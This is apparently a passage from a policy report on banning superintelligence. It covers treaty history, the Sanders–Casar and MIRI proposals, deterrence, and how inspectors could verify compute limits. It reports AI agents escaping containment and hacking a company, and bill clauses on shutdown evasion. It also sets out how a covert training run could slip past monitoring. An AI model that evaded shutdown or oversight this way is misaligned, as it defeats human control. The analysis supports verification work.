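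No birth of a cloned human has been confirmed. The company Clonaid announced one in December 2002 but never produced proof. Dozens of countries have national laws against reproductive cloning, but biological obstacles have probably been as important as law in preventing it. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and a doctor who tried to clone a person would expect many failed pregnancies and perhaps sick children. Sandberg points out that demand is also low, since most people who want a child can have one in other ways.

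Negotiations over AI could fail the way the cloning talks did. Governments might all reject superintelligence and still fail to agree on whether to ban the training runs and research that could lead to it. A treaty on enhancement could fail for a similar reason if one group wanted to ban all heritable editing and another wanted to allow it to prevent disease. But the cloning case also shows that a treaty isn't always necessary, because national laws may be enough when few people want a technology and it doesn't work well.

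### Whether treaties usually achieve their aims

Five famous cases can't show how often treaties work. For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured the effects of treaties between more than two countries. Their main statistical analysis combined the results of the 82 better studies. *Lessons for COP30* mistakenly describes this as an analysis of 250,000 agreements, which is roughly the number of treaties that exist.

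The studies measured different things, such as child labour, pollution and trade, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. If a treaty appears to cut pollution by 10 percent with a standard error of 5 percentage points, the Z-statistic is 2. A cut of 2 percent with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points gives a Z-statistic of 4. The Z-statistic is therefore a better guide to how clearly a study detected an effect than to how large the effect was.

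Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. The team found no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic rewards while facing few consequences for ignoring them.

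The team also compared four features of the treaties outside trade and finance. Enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results, while procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not. The researchers had announced a comparison by enforcement in their published plan for the review, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, so they are less likely to have picked out a chance result. The finding also fits the earlier model of cheating. If the penalty *F* is zero, a country that expects to gain from cheating will cheat unless inspectors are certain to catch it.

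But these results don't prove that adding penalties to a treaty would make it work, because governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. Poirier and Hoffman also acknowledge that some treaties may show no benefit because nobody has studied them rigorously enough. And an average can hide exceptions such as the Montreal Protocol, which belongs to a category that showed no measurable effect overall.

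The study's team found that treaties had larger effects around the time of signing. Hoffman says in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that studies of ratification found much smaller effects, and studies of a treaty's entry into force found none. The team thinks negotiation itself may change how governments behave. Governments may also sign once they have already decided to change course, as Nixon had done on biological weapons before the treaty existed.

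Treaties negotiated among fewer countries also seemed to do better. Poirier mentions groups of fewer than about five in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work*. This is mildly encouraging for a superintelligence ban that starts with the United States and China, but the ban would eventually have to cover nearly every country.

### Technologies that nobody pursued

People sometimes hold back from a technology without a treaty. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists technologies that people did not pursue despite what seemed a large incentive. AI Impacts is looking for cases where concern about ethics or harm to others outweighed what an actor stood to gain. It has examined three cases and names eleven more as plausible.

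AI Impacts has estimated the value at stake in three cases. It values geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. It values the nuclear power that some countries gave up at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, plus 1,000 to 10,000 lives. The third case is challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts estimates that doing without them during the Covid-19 pandemic cost $1 trillion to $10 trillion and led to 100,000 to a million deaths.

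A technology can be worth a lot to the world without giving anyone much reason to develop it. The benefits of geoengineering would be spread across the planet, and most of them are decades away. No company could charge everyone for a cooler climate. A country badly threatened by heat might still gain enough to act alone, but any one actor's incentive is much smaller than the total benefit.

Ethics boards decide whether challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers, can go ahead. AI Impacts notes that people will blame a board if a volunteer dies, but are unlikely to blame it for deaths that a faster trial would have prevented. Board members therefore had a personal incentive to refuse. Drug companies did stand to gain from a faster vaccine, so there was some real temptation to run the trials. Restraint was also incomplete, because British researchers began infecting volunteers with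 the Covid virus in 2021.

Nuclear power is the best test of the three because a country that builds a reactor gets the electricity itself. Italy and Germany closed working plants after public opposition, but they could buy energy elsewhere and didn't need other countries to stop as well. France kept its reactors, and China has built many more. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, a LessWrong post, argues that AI will be harder to restrain than nuclear power because its rewards come sooner. A company can train and release a model within a year, whereas a nuclear plant takes many years to build and pay for itself.

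Several of the eleven unexamined cases look weaker still. Airships lost most of their appeal once aeroplanes were faster and safer. Companies could replace CFCs, and dietary restrictions are hardly a technology. The Soviet Union tried using nuclear explosions in construction many times before it stopped. For most of the past fifty years, scientists had no precise way to edit a human embryo, so their apparent restraint over human genetic engineering meant giving up very little until recently. There are strong incentives to develop the weapons on the list, but the best-documented cheating has also involved them.

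### What the record leaves out

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how much the historical record depends on luck. Zilinskas says that nearly everything known about it came from former staff of its civilian branch, and that the official documents are still secret. If they had stayed silent, the Biological Weapons Convention might now appear to have succeeded without inspections.

Any count of breaches leaves out those that stayed secret. If half of all secret programmes eventually became public, two known programmes would suggest about four in total; if only one in ten did, they would suggest about twenty. Nobody knows the true share. The problem is smallest for CFCs, which leave evidence in the air, and largest for work that needs only a few ordinary laboratories. A cloned child would look like any other child, so the lack of a confirmed birth doesn't prove that there has been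 none.

The record can also mislead in the other direction, making restraint look easier than it is, because it includes countries that were never tempted. A country that never wanted biological weapons counts as compliant, just like one that wanted them badly and held back. These weapons have long provoked disgust, and Goldblat (1997) writes in *The Biological Weapons Convention* that people have considered the use of poison and disease in war treacherous since ancient times. Many of the convention's 186 parties probably gave up nothing they had planned to acquire.

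The way AI Impacts finds cases adds to this problem. According to its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, researchers brainstorm and ask other people for possible examples of restraint, then choose promising ones to study. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint happens, but the collection can't show how often people resist because it leaves out the temptations they gave in to. Maas's point about abandoned projects suggests a bias in the opposite direction, because some real restraint never becomes public.

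A substantial risk can also go unnoticed in a short record. By the same arithmetic, even if the chance of a cloned birth were 5 percent each year, thirty years without one would not be very surprising.

### Conditions that recur in the successes

Restraint held best where people had little to give up. CFC makers had substitutes, the Asilomar biologists lost only a few months, and hardly anyone wanted a cloned baby. States that wanted the bomb had to give up more under the NPT, and the great powers used threats and security guarantees to keep some of them from building it. A ban on superintelligence would probably require giving up more than any of these, given what investors and governments expect from AI. Existing systems and specialised AI could serve as partial substitutes, much as new refrigerants did for CFCs, but neither would replace the military advantage a government might hope to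 gain from superintelligence.

The target of a ban was also usually easy to recognise. Chemists can tell CFC-11 from a permitted gas, and everyone agrees on what a cloned birth is. Transferring an edited embryo is just as easy to recognise, and crossing a compute threshold is nearly as easy. Research on better training methods is harder to classify, as is biological defence work, because the same discovery may improve both a harmless system and a forbidden one.

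In the ozone case, outsiders could find a breach without the offender's help, and satellites partly allow this for nuclear plants. Large data centres are probably more like nuclear plants, while a small group working on training methods would be hard to detect, like a Soviet laboratory. An edited child is also hard to identify because an edit can copy a natural variant. Inspectors might need the parents' DNA or someone from the clinic who was willing to talk.

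Penalties worked best when the offender depended on others. American biologists needed grants from the NIH, and CFC producers needed permission from their own governments. The Soviet Union had no such dependence, and North Korea has endured heavy sanctions. AI companies depend on chips and electricity that governments can cut off, so a government that sincerely wanted a ban could enforce it. The United States and China would be much harder to punish, so a ban would hold only if each believed its restraint was worthwhile.

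Human enhancement currently looks most like cloning, since heritable editing is still risky and embryo testing already helps many couples avoid genetic disease. If editing became safe and raised abilities that parents valued, demand could grow and the resemblance would weaken. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for fourteen years under the Biological Weapons Convention before Pasechnik defected. If a clinic had edited embryos in secret for that long, the authorities could still close it and prevent further births, but a secret project might be able to build superintelligence in that time.

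## What draft treaties and bills against superintelligence would do

The Biological Weapons Convention is hard to enforce partly because the same experiment can be legal or illegal depending on its purpose. A ban on superintelligence has a similar problem, since nobody can be sure in advance whether a training run will produce a better office assistant or a system that escapes human control. Two national bills from September 2026, Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and a British bill from the MP Alex Sobel, deal with this by forbidding AI systems with certain abilities. The nonprofit Control AI supports Sobel's bill, according to Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The MIRI agreement of November 2025 instead restricts the computing power and research that developers would need.

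Sources disagree about when Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* gives 3 September, but that day's press release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, calls the bill "forthcoming". According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later.

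### Defining superintelligence by ability

When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, they described superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. They no longer mentioned AI that only matches people.

A court would have to decide how to count domains. Suppose an AI system is better than people at mathematics, programming and translation but worse at law, medicine, teaching and management. It is better in three of seven domains, so it is legal. If the prosecutor splits mathematics into algebra, geometry and statistics, it is better in five of nine and is illegal. The court would also need to know whether to compare the system with an ordinary person or with the best expert in each field.

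Proving that a system could destroy humanity is even harder, because nobody can safely test this. The prosecution would have to rely on simulations and expert witnesses, and the defence could easily find experts who disagreed.

In addition to these tests, the bill forbids systems with "precursor" traits. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* says these include evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, helping to design weapons of mass destruction and self-improvement. These traits are easier to test for, but they may be too common. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has them. The sponsors do say that AI models can already hack into computers and automate research on smarter AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that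 when Sanders announced the bill, he cited a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face.

Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* is more reassuring and says the bill wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. Much would depend on whether a model that can carry out a cyberattack, but has safeguards that normally stop it, counts as having a dangerous trait. The sponsors want a new federal department to supervise the removal of such abilities, so a company might be able to keep a model once they are removed. But the precursor rules could affect ordinary AI companies long before anyone came close to superintelligence.

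### Restricting compute and research

MIRI's researchers also define superintelligence by ability, but inspectors enforcing their proposed treaty would rarely need the definition. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the proposal from If Anyone Builds It, defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It also presumes that anyone who trains AI beyond the treaty's limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so an inspector would only have to show that a developer crossed the limit.

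A compute limit is much easier to enforce, but it will sometimes stop harmless projects and miss dangerous ones. MIRI set its limit low to be cautious. The American bill also uses compute, but to define advanced AI rather than superintelligence. It would pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, ten times MIRI's limit for new training runs. After the pause, companies would need federal approval to deploy such systems. The head of the new department would adjust the compute threshold each year.

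The limits on research are harder to apply. The website's draft defines the methods behind advanced AI very broadly, to include choosing training data and dividing work among chips. It leaves out methods that don't change the trained model, such as better ways of writing prompts. Finding a prompt that made an old model far more capable would therefore not be restricted, but improving an algorithm for planning delivery routes might be, if the same algorithm also made AI training more efficient.

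The draft describes its definition of AI as possibly too broad and in need of refining so that it clearly excludes spellcheckers. But if the treaty covered only machine learning, researchers might look for another route to superintelligence.

To keep up with such changes, the head of the treaty's agency could revise the compute limits and the boundaries of forbidden research immediately in an emergency. The revisions would lapse after thirty days unless the agency's council approved them. This power is sensible for a fast-moving technology, but a scientist could start a legal project and find it forbidden the next day, and courts are usually reluctant to punish people who had no fair warning.

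Drafters of enhancement laws face a similar choice. If a law forbids editing embryos for enhancement, a court has to decide whether lowering a healthy child's future risk of heart disease is enhancement or medicine. A ban on starting a pregnancy with any edited embryo avoids that question, but it also stops parents from using editing to prevent a serious disease.

### Who would join, and in what order

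The two versions of the MIRI plan give power to different countries. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China are the first members of an executive council and can add others later. A small council can change the rules quickly, and the two countries whose cooperation matters most would control it. The website's draft has a council of fifteen, made up of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and ten elected members. Each member has one vote, and a majority can order an inspection at short notice.

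The larger council would be better at enforcing the treaty against a great power, because eight votes would be enough to send inspectors to an American or Chinese data centre. For the same reason, the United States and China would be less likely to accept it. They would find a council of two easier to join, but if its decisions need both votes, either country could block action against itself, as Russia can in a dispute over biological weapons. Scher and colleagues partly avoid this problem by letting each country gather its own evidence about the other.

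Other countries would join partly because they would lose a lot by staying out. Under the website's draft, only members could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, though a country whose businesses depended on AI would lose more. Scher and colleagues would add security benefits for countries that join and economic sanctions for some that refuse. They expect the United States and China together to attract nearly all other countries.

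Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, but many governments don't recognise it as a state. The website suggests copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The American bill would make it national policy to seek international agreements, but its ban would take effect without them. Scher and colleagues think a halt by the United States alone would gain about six months, which is how long the nearest Chinese company would need to match the best American models. Building superintelligence could take much longer. Still, an American law would do little to prevent superintelligence unless other countries soon followed.

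Scher and colleagues admit that governments aren't ready for the full agreement, so they propose starting with measures that build confidence and make AI projects more transparent, and limiting training later. Arms control has often developed this way, and a government could take the early steps without believing that superintelligence would kill everyone.

But a slow start makes enforcement harder. More chips would spread around the world, and governments might build secret facilities. Someone might also train a model that is dangerous to run. Inspectors would then have to watch how people use AI as well as how they train it, which Scher and colleagues say would be more invasive. The website recommends against smaller first steps for governments that are already worried, on the grounds that the situation is out of hand.

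### Penalties within a country

Under the American bill, an ordinary employee of a company that broke the law could face a ten-year ban from working in the AI industry. The new department could order a company to change or disable a dangerous system, or disconnect it from the internet. The company might lose its permission to operate and forfeit the property involved. In the worst case, the government could dissolve it, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

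Company decision-makers and independent developers who recklessly break certain rules could get up to twenty years in prison. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. This standard protects an engineer who made an honest mistake about what a system could do, but it could also protect the overconfident developers described by the unilateralist's curse. Someone who sincerely believed a project was safe might argue that they hadn't ignored any risk.

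These penalties would probably stop large American companies, which have too many staff, investors and buildings to hide. Researchers could still move to a country without a ban. The sponsors want to use export controls to prevent work abroad, but controls on chips would have less effect on a country that could make its own.

### Penalties between countries

The first penalties in the MIRI agreement are diplomatic pressure, visa bans and economic sanctions. Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment would apply mainly to countries outside the agreement. If these measures failed, members could disrupt a project directly.

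Sanctions might be too slow to stop a government that openly broke the agreement. Scher and colleagues would let countries keep their existing AI chips under supervision so that people could go on using today's models, but a violator could then start a large training run quickly. If the world dismantled its AI chips and chip factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning time because they think a treaty requiring countries to destroy their chips would be harder to agree on. They are optimistic that inspections and political will could make up for it, but North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons through two decades of sanctions.

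The website's draft also requires each member to help with, or at least not obstruct, other members' reasonable measures against a forbidden project. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty never promised this much. If one member attacked a data centre in a country outside the treaty, that country's allies within the treaty might have to stand aside, even if they had promised to defend it. The draft includes a process for settling disputes first, to reduce unnecessary attacks. Governments with many alliances would probably want a precise definition of "reasonable" before they signed.

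### Deterrence without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposes deterrence instead. They argue that no great power would let a rival gain permanent dominance through superintelligence, or lose control of it. A state that saw a rival getting close could sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks that ruined its training runs and, if those failed, with physical attacks on data centres. If every state expects this, none has much reason to try to build superintelligence. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed.

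The proposal's main advantage is that it doesn't require states to sign a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think rivals are already roughly in a position to deter each other by threatening to attack AI projects. They suggest ways to make this more stable, such as building data centres away from cities and making clear in advance what would provoke an attack. They also want governments to keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists. States could keep improving AI as long as their rivals didn't feel threatened enough to attack, so the proposal isn't a ban.

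The threat of sabotage deters a state only if its rivals can tell when it is getting close to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that this is harder to detect than the proposal assumes. Spies can count data centres, but they might miss a better training method.

Intelligence agencies might also raise false alarms. If 5 of every 100 large AI projects were dangerous, and agencies identified 90 percent of the dangerous ones but wrongly suspected 10 percent of the rest, they would raise about 14 alarms, 9 or 10 of them false. A government that attacked after every alarm would be wrong about two times in three.

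In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr were unconvinced by the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A country that retaliates against a nuclear attack is responding to something everyone can see, whereas one that bombs a data centre to prevent superintelligence is striking first, based on a forecast that the victim may think is a pretext. If both countries have nuclear weapons, the attack could start the kind of war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

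Sabotage may not work for long, because a developer could restore a damaged model from a backup and move the next training run underground. The attacker would then have to strike again, against a better-prepared and much angrier rival.

A treaty could reduce the risk of misjudgement because its members would agree beforehand on what was forbidden. An illegal training run of 10^25 FLOP is a clearer reason to act than a general impression that a rival is getting close to superintelligence. But the MIRI agreement also ultimately relies on force, so it too could lead to war if a nuclear power refused to stop.

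### How a ban would end

Only the pause in the American bill is meant to end, once the new department is fully staffed and has written its safety rules. During the pause, companies couldn't train, modify or fine-tune covered systems, according to The Standard. This could stop a company from retraining a model to fix a safety problem, unless the department made exceptions.

The president would choose the head of the department, so the length of the pause would depend heavily on who was in office. A president who disliked AI could leave posts empty and keep the pause going for years, while one who wanted faster progress could fill them quickly and accept weak rules.

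The MIRI agreement has no fixed end date. Scher and colleagues suggest keeping the ban until researchers have succeeded for years in making AI systems do what people intend, experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse are in place. Governments could add other conditions, such as a plan for mass unemployment. With so many conditions, a country that wanted the ban to continue could always find one that hadn't been met.

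Lifting the ban could set off a rush. If companies kept making chips for permitted uses and the world's stock doubled every two years, there would be about a thousand times as many chips after a twenty-year halt as at the start. If the limits on training were then removed all at once, developers could train systems far larger than any they had studied, and each would worry that the others were about to do so.

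The drafters partly answer this with another condition, a single AI project under international monitoring that "proceeds with due caution". Countries that shared one project would have less reason to race. The council could also raise the compute limit in small steps and check the results each time. The ban on research into better training methods would help, since there would be fewer unused discoveries to exploit. But all this assumes that governments end the ban together and on purpose. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders may come to fear a secret project more than they trust the agreement, and consider abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence themselves.

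### The power to enforce

A government that can inspect every large data centre and track AI researchers could misuse that power. Scher and colleagues accept this objection but think the present course is worse. They argue that if someone built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. A ban would give everyone else time to set up better institutions first.

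They also point out that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of some nuclear research. They suggest limiting the new powers through narrow rules, transparency and joint control by several countries.

Their main reply is convincing only to people who think superintelligence is a real possibility. Someone who doubts it will arrive within a century would see a definite loss of freedom now in exchange for protection against a distant danger. Existing surveillance offers little reassurance either, because people who worry about government power often object to that too. And a council led by the United States and China would still give those two governments great influence over who could use advanced AI.

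The American bill would concentrate power more directly, in a department whose head the president appoints. That department could inspect models, refuse permission to release them and disable systems it considered dangerous. A president could use these powers to favour a friendly company over its competitors. Enhancement bans are less worrying in this respect because they mostly extend the work of existing medical regulators, although government inspection of embryos for illegal edits would intrude on something very private.

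### How people received the bills

Several employees of AI companies supported the American bill. According to Cappelletti, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out either very well or very badly, and objected to "playing such games". Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz called catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. They spoke for themselves, not their employers, but their support suggests that some of the people a ban would restrict might help enforce it.

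The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, only partly supported the proposal. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supported a new AI agency and said a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for several years, but he opposed a permanent ban by one country. He wrote on 3 September, before the full text was available, though the ban was still permanent when Sanders and Casar introduced the bill.

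Raus rejects bans altogether, arguing that one would stop AI models from improving at all and that China wouldn't obey it. He says the United States should enforce its existing laws against fraud and hacking instead. Enforcing those laws is a reasonable way to deal with crimes that people can investigate afterwards, but it wouldn't help if the first serious failure killed everyone, which is what the bill's supporters fear.

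President Trump is a more immediate obstacle. The day before Sanders introduced the bill, Trump told the United Nations that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He used the word to mean AI in general, but he clearly opposed broad restrictions.

Cappelletti thought the bill had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. HK01 reported that Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, and that Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers in the House, called for the new Congress to adopt a pause and a ban on its first day. Neither version of the bill has left committee. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to introduce them again. Even if both chambers passed the bill, Trump could veto it, and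 overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber.

The British government has refused to support a ban. Bills that the government opposes rarely become law, so Sobel's bill is unlikely to pass unless ministers change their minds.

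## Technical studies of whether a breach of an AI ban could be detected

Penalties for building superintelligence won't deter anyone unless other parties can detect the project. Technical studies published since late 2024 suggest that large collections of chips could probably be found, that it would be harder for inspectors to tell what the chips are doing, and that forbidden research would be hardest to catch.

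### The limits that inspectors would enforce

The MIRI agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of those above 10^22. Before starting a monitored run, a developer would have to report it, let inspectors see the code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. People could keep up to 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites.

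Suppose an H100 delivers about 10^15 useful FLOP a second, which assumes low-precision arithmetic and a chip that is busy half the time. Sixteen of them deliver 1.6 × 10^16 a second, so the time they need to reach each limit is:

10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) = 625,000 seconds, or about a week

10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) = 62.5 million seconds, or about two years

Someone with 16 chips at home could easily reach the monitored range, but would have to run them for two years to break the ban on large training runs.

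By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the upper limit of 10^24 FLOP, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about five times that. Anyone can download many of these models, so a treaty couldn't remove them from circulation. The agreement would let people keep using them but would forbid further training of more than 10^23 FLOP on any of them.

That third limit looks like a weak point. Sixteen H100s would reach 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks, compared with two years for the main limit, so illegally improving an old model would be easier to hide than training a new one.

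### Finding the chips that already exist

Each government would first order everyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents to register them. Officials would compare the register with sales records from chip makers and server companies, interview the technicians who build data centres, and visit suspicious buildings. Foreign inspectors would check samples of the sales records and watch when owners moved their chips. Large data centres could stay in place under the same owners, with added monitoring. Owners of smaller collections would move their chips into a monitored building and use them over the internet, as customers of cloud companies already do.

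Satellites help detect only the biggest sites. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 70 megawatts before cooling, and the transmission lines that supply them are visible from space. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors also visit all aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of power, to make sure nobody has turned one into a data centre. Sixteen H100s draw only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home electric car charger, so they don't need power lines that a satellite could pick out.

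The MIRI plan would therefore register the largest collections first:

| H100s in one place | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for registering them | Usefulness of satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Some |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | None |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | None |

Most of these deadlines fall just before the chips could finish a forbidden run. But the largest sites could finish one within hours, so inspectors would need to know where they were before the agreement took effect. The two-year deadline for the smallest collections conflicts with the text of the agreement, which gives governments 120 days to register everything.

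Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. In the earlier *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart thought that looking for secret data centres might work above about 50,000 chips, but that a treaty shouldn't depend on it, because a government could hide AI chips among ordinary computers. A site with 50,000 H100s could finish a forbidden training run in under six hours. Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips, starting at the factory.

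If a government suspected a hidden site in another country, it could ask for a surprise inspection. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, but no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. The executive council would have to agree unanimously to each one, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. However, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, that other parties could presume that a country refusing to cooperate is cheating, as they do with nuclear inspections.

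### What chip smuggling suggests

The United States already restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, so smuggling gives some idea of how many chips might escape a treaty. Scher and colleagues write that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China. They give no source for this estimate and its range is tenfold, so it is closer to an informed guess than a measurement.

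Even the lower figure is worrying. If authorities recovered 99 percent of 100,000 smuggled chips, the remaining 1,000, gathered in one place, could still reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. Split into groups of 16, they would fill about 60 sites, none of which would have to register.

Chip smuggling would probably be less common under a treaty than under the present export controls. China has little reason to enforce an American law that keeps useful chips out of the country, but under a treaty it would have promised to find them. Current smuggling is better evidence of what would happen if a government only pretended to look for them. Chips already missing from the official sales records would be convenient for a secret state project.

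Time would help inspectors in one respect. AI chips usually last only a few years, so a secret project that couldn't replace its chips would slowly lose them.

### Tracking new chips

Controlling new chips should be easier because few companies can make them, a bottleneck that fertility medicine lacks. TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three of its plants use the process behind most AI chips. Two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory these chips need. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make leading AI chips.

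Monitors would record each chip at the factory and follow it through packaging, sale and delivery until someone installed it at a monitored site. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving installed chips. Inspectors would count a broken chip as working until they had certified its destruction, so that an owner couldn't report working chips as broken and keep them. Any factory that monitors couldn't check would have to stop making AI chips.

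China is developing its own supply chain, so foreign monitors would need access to Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones. Building a new supply chain in secret would be very difficult because it would need machines that only ASML makes. Scher and Thiergart think that tracking these machines would probably prevent secret chip production for years. But they worry that a highly capable AI system might help someone find another way to make the chips, which is one reason to start a ban before such systems exist.

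### Telling training from ordinary use

The MIRI agreement would let people keep using existing AI models, so inspectors would have to check what the chips at a monitored site were doing. If they couldn't check, the owner would have to switch the chips off. This would reliably prevent forbidden training, but it would be unpopular with the businesses and governments that rely on those models.

One promising method is to slow down the connections between chips. During training, chips constantly send each other large updates to the model's numbers, while chips running a finished model mostly send out text. Engineers could keep fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and allow only slow ones between groups. Each group could still serve customers, but the groups couldn't efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing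 equipment, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code.

However, 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP by themselves in about three months, so at MIRI's limits, slow connections would have to be combined with smaller groups of chips or other checks. Slow connections would also stop working as a safeguard if researchers learned to train models well over them, and the MIRI agreement bans research on that problem.

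Inspectors could also account for how each data centre uses its chips. The operator would log every job, and inspectors would repeat a sample of the jobs elsewhere to see whether the log was accurate. They would then add up the chip time these jobs used to check that too little was left over for a forbidden run.

These accounts would have to be very precise. In 30 days, a site with 10,000 H100s can perform about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. To rule out a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to account for more than 96 percent of that. At a site ten times as large, they would have to account for more than 99.6 percent. Real chips sit idle, crash and repeat work, so some time would always be hard to explain. Baker and colleagues suggest using power meters to estimate how much computing a site has done, but they list this among the unsolved engineering problems.

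Companies and armies will want to hide their software and data from foreign inspectors, for the reasons Coe and Vaynman describe. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a way to check what a data centre has run without exposing either. For each job, the hardware would produce a short code from the data. Nobody could work out the data from the code, but any change to the data would give a different code. The operator would hand over the code at once and later bring the data to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and guarded. Software there would confirm that the data matched the code, test whether the job was legal, and reveal only the answer.

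Some of the technology needed to detect a breach already works. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined. Each side inspected the code and then ran it on private data without showing the data to the others. The demonstration used confidential computing, a security feature of recent Nvidia chips that keeps data secret while the chip processes it. All three organisations wanted the demonstration to succeed, so it didn't test whether the system could withstand cheating. Harack thinks the technology is good enough for commercial models, but he wouldn't rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it.

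### Which methods are ready

Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate ways of checking compliance with an agreement. One uses security features inside AI chips. Two use devices outside the chips, one to intercept data passing between them and the other to measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. These three are closest to being ready for use. A determined state could probably get around the technical methods until engineers have developed them much further.

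The main estimates of how long this would take are:

| Method | When it could be ready |
|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Now, if governments give them access (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Soon, but nobody knows how well they would work (Baker and colleagues) |
| Devices fitted outside existing chips | Perhaps several months (Harack and colleagues), or one to two years to develop and another to install (Scher and Thiergart) |
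| New security features inside chips | At least two years (Scher and Thiergart), then several more before enough chips have them (Harack and colleagues) |
| A full system for checking what data centres compute | Not today, but within five years of serious effort (Harack and colleagues) |

The two estimates for devices outside the chips differ partly because they are for different kinds of device. Harack and colleagues describe simple devices with a narrow purpose, such as recording network traffic, while Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it.

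New features inside a chip are slower to introduce and harder to trust. Nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. If an American company built the monitoring feature, Chinese officials might reasonably suspect that it also spied on them. Both countries could supervise the making of a simpler device in an older kind of factory.

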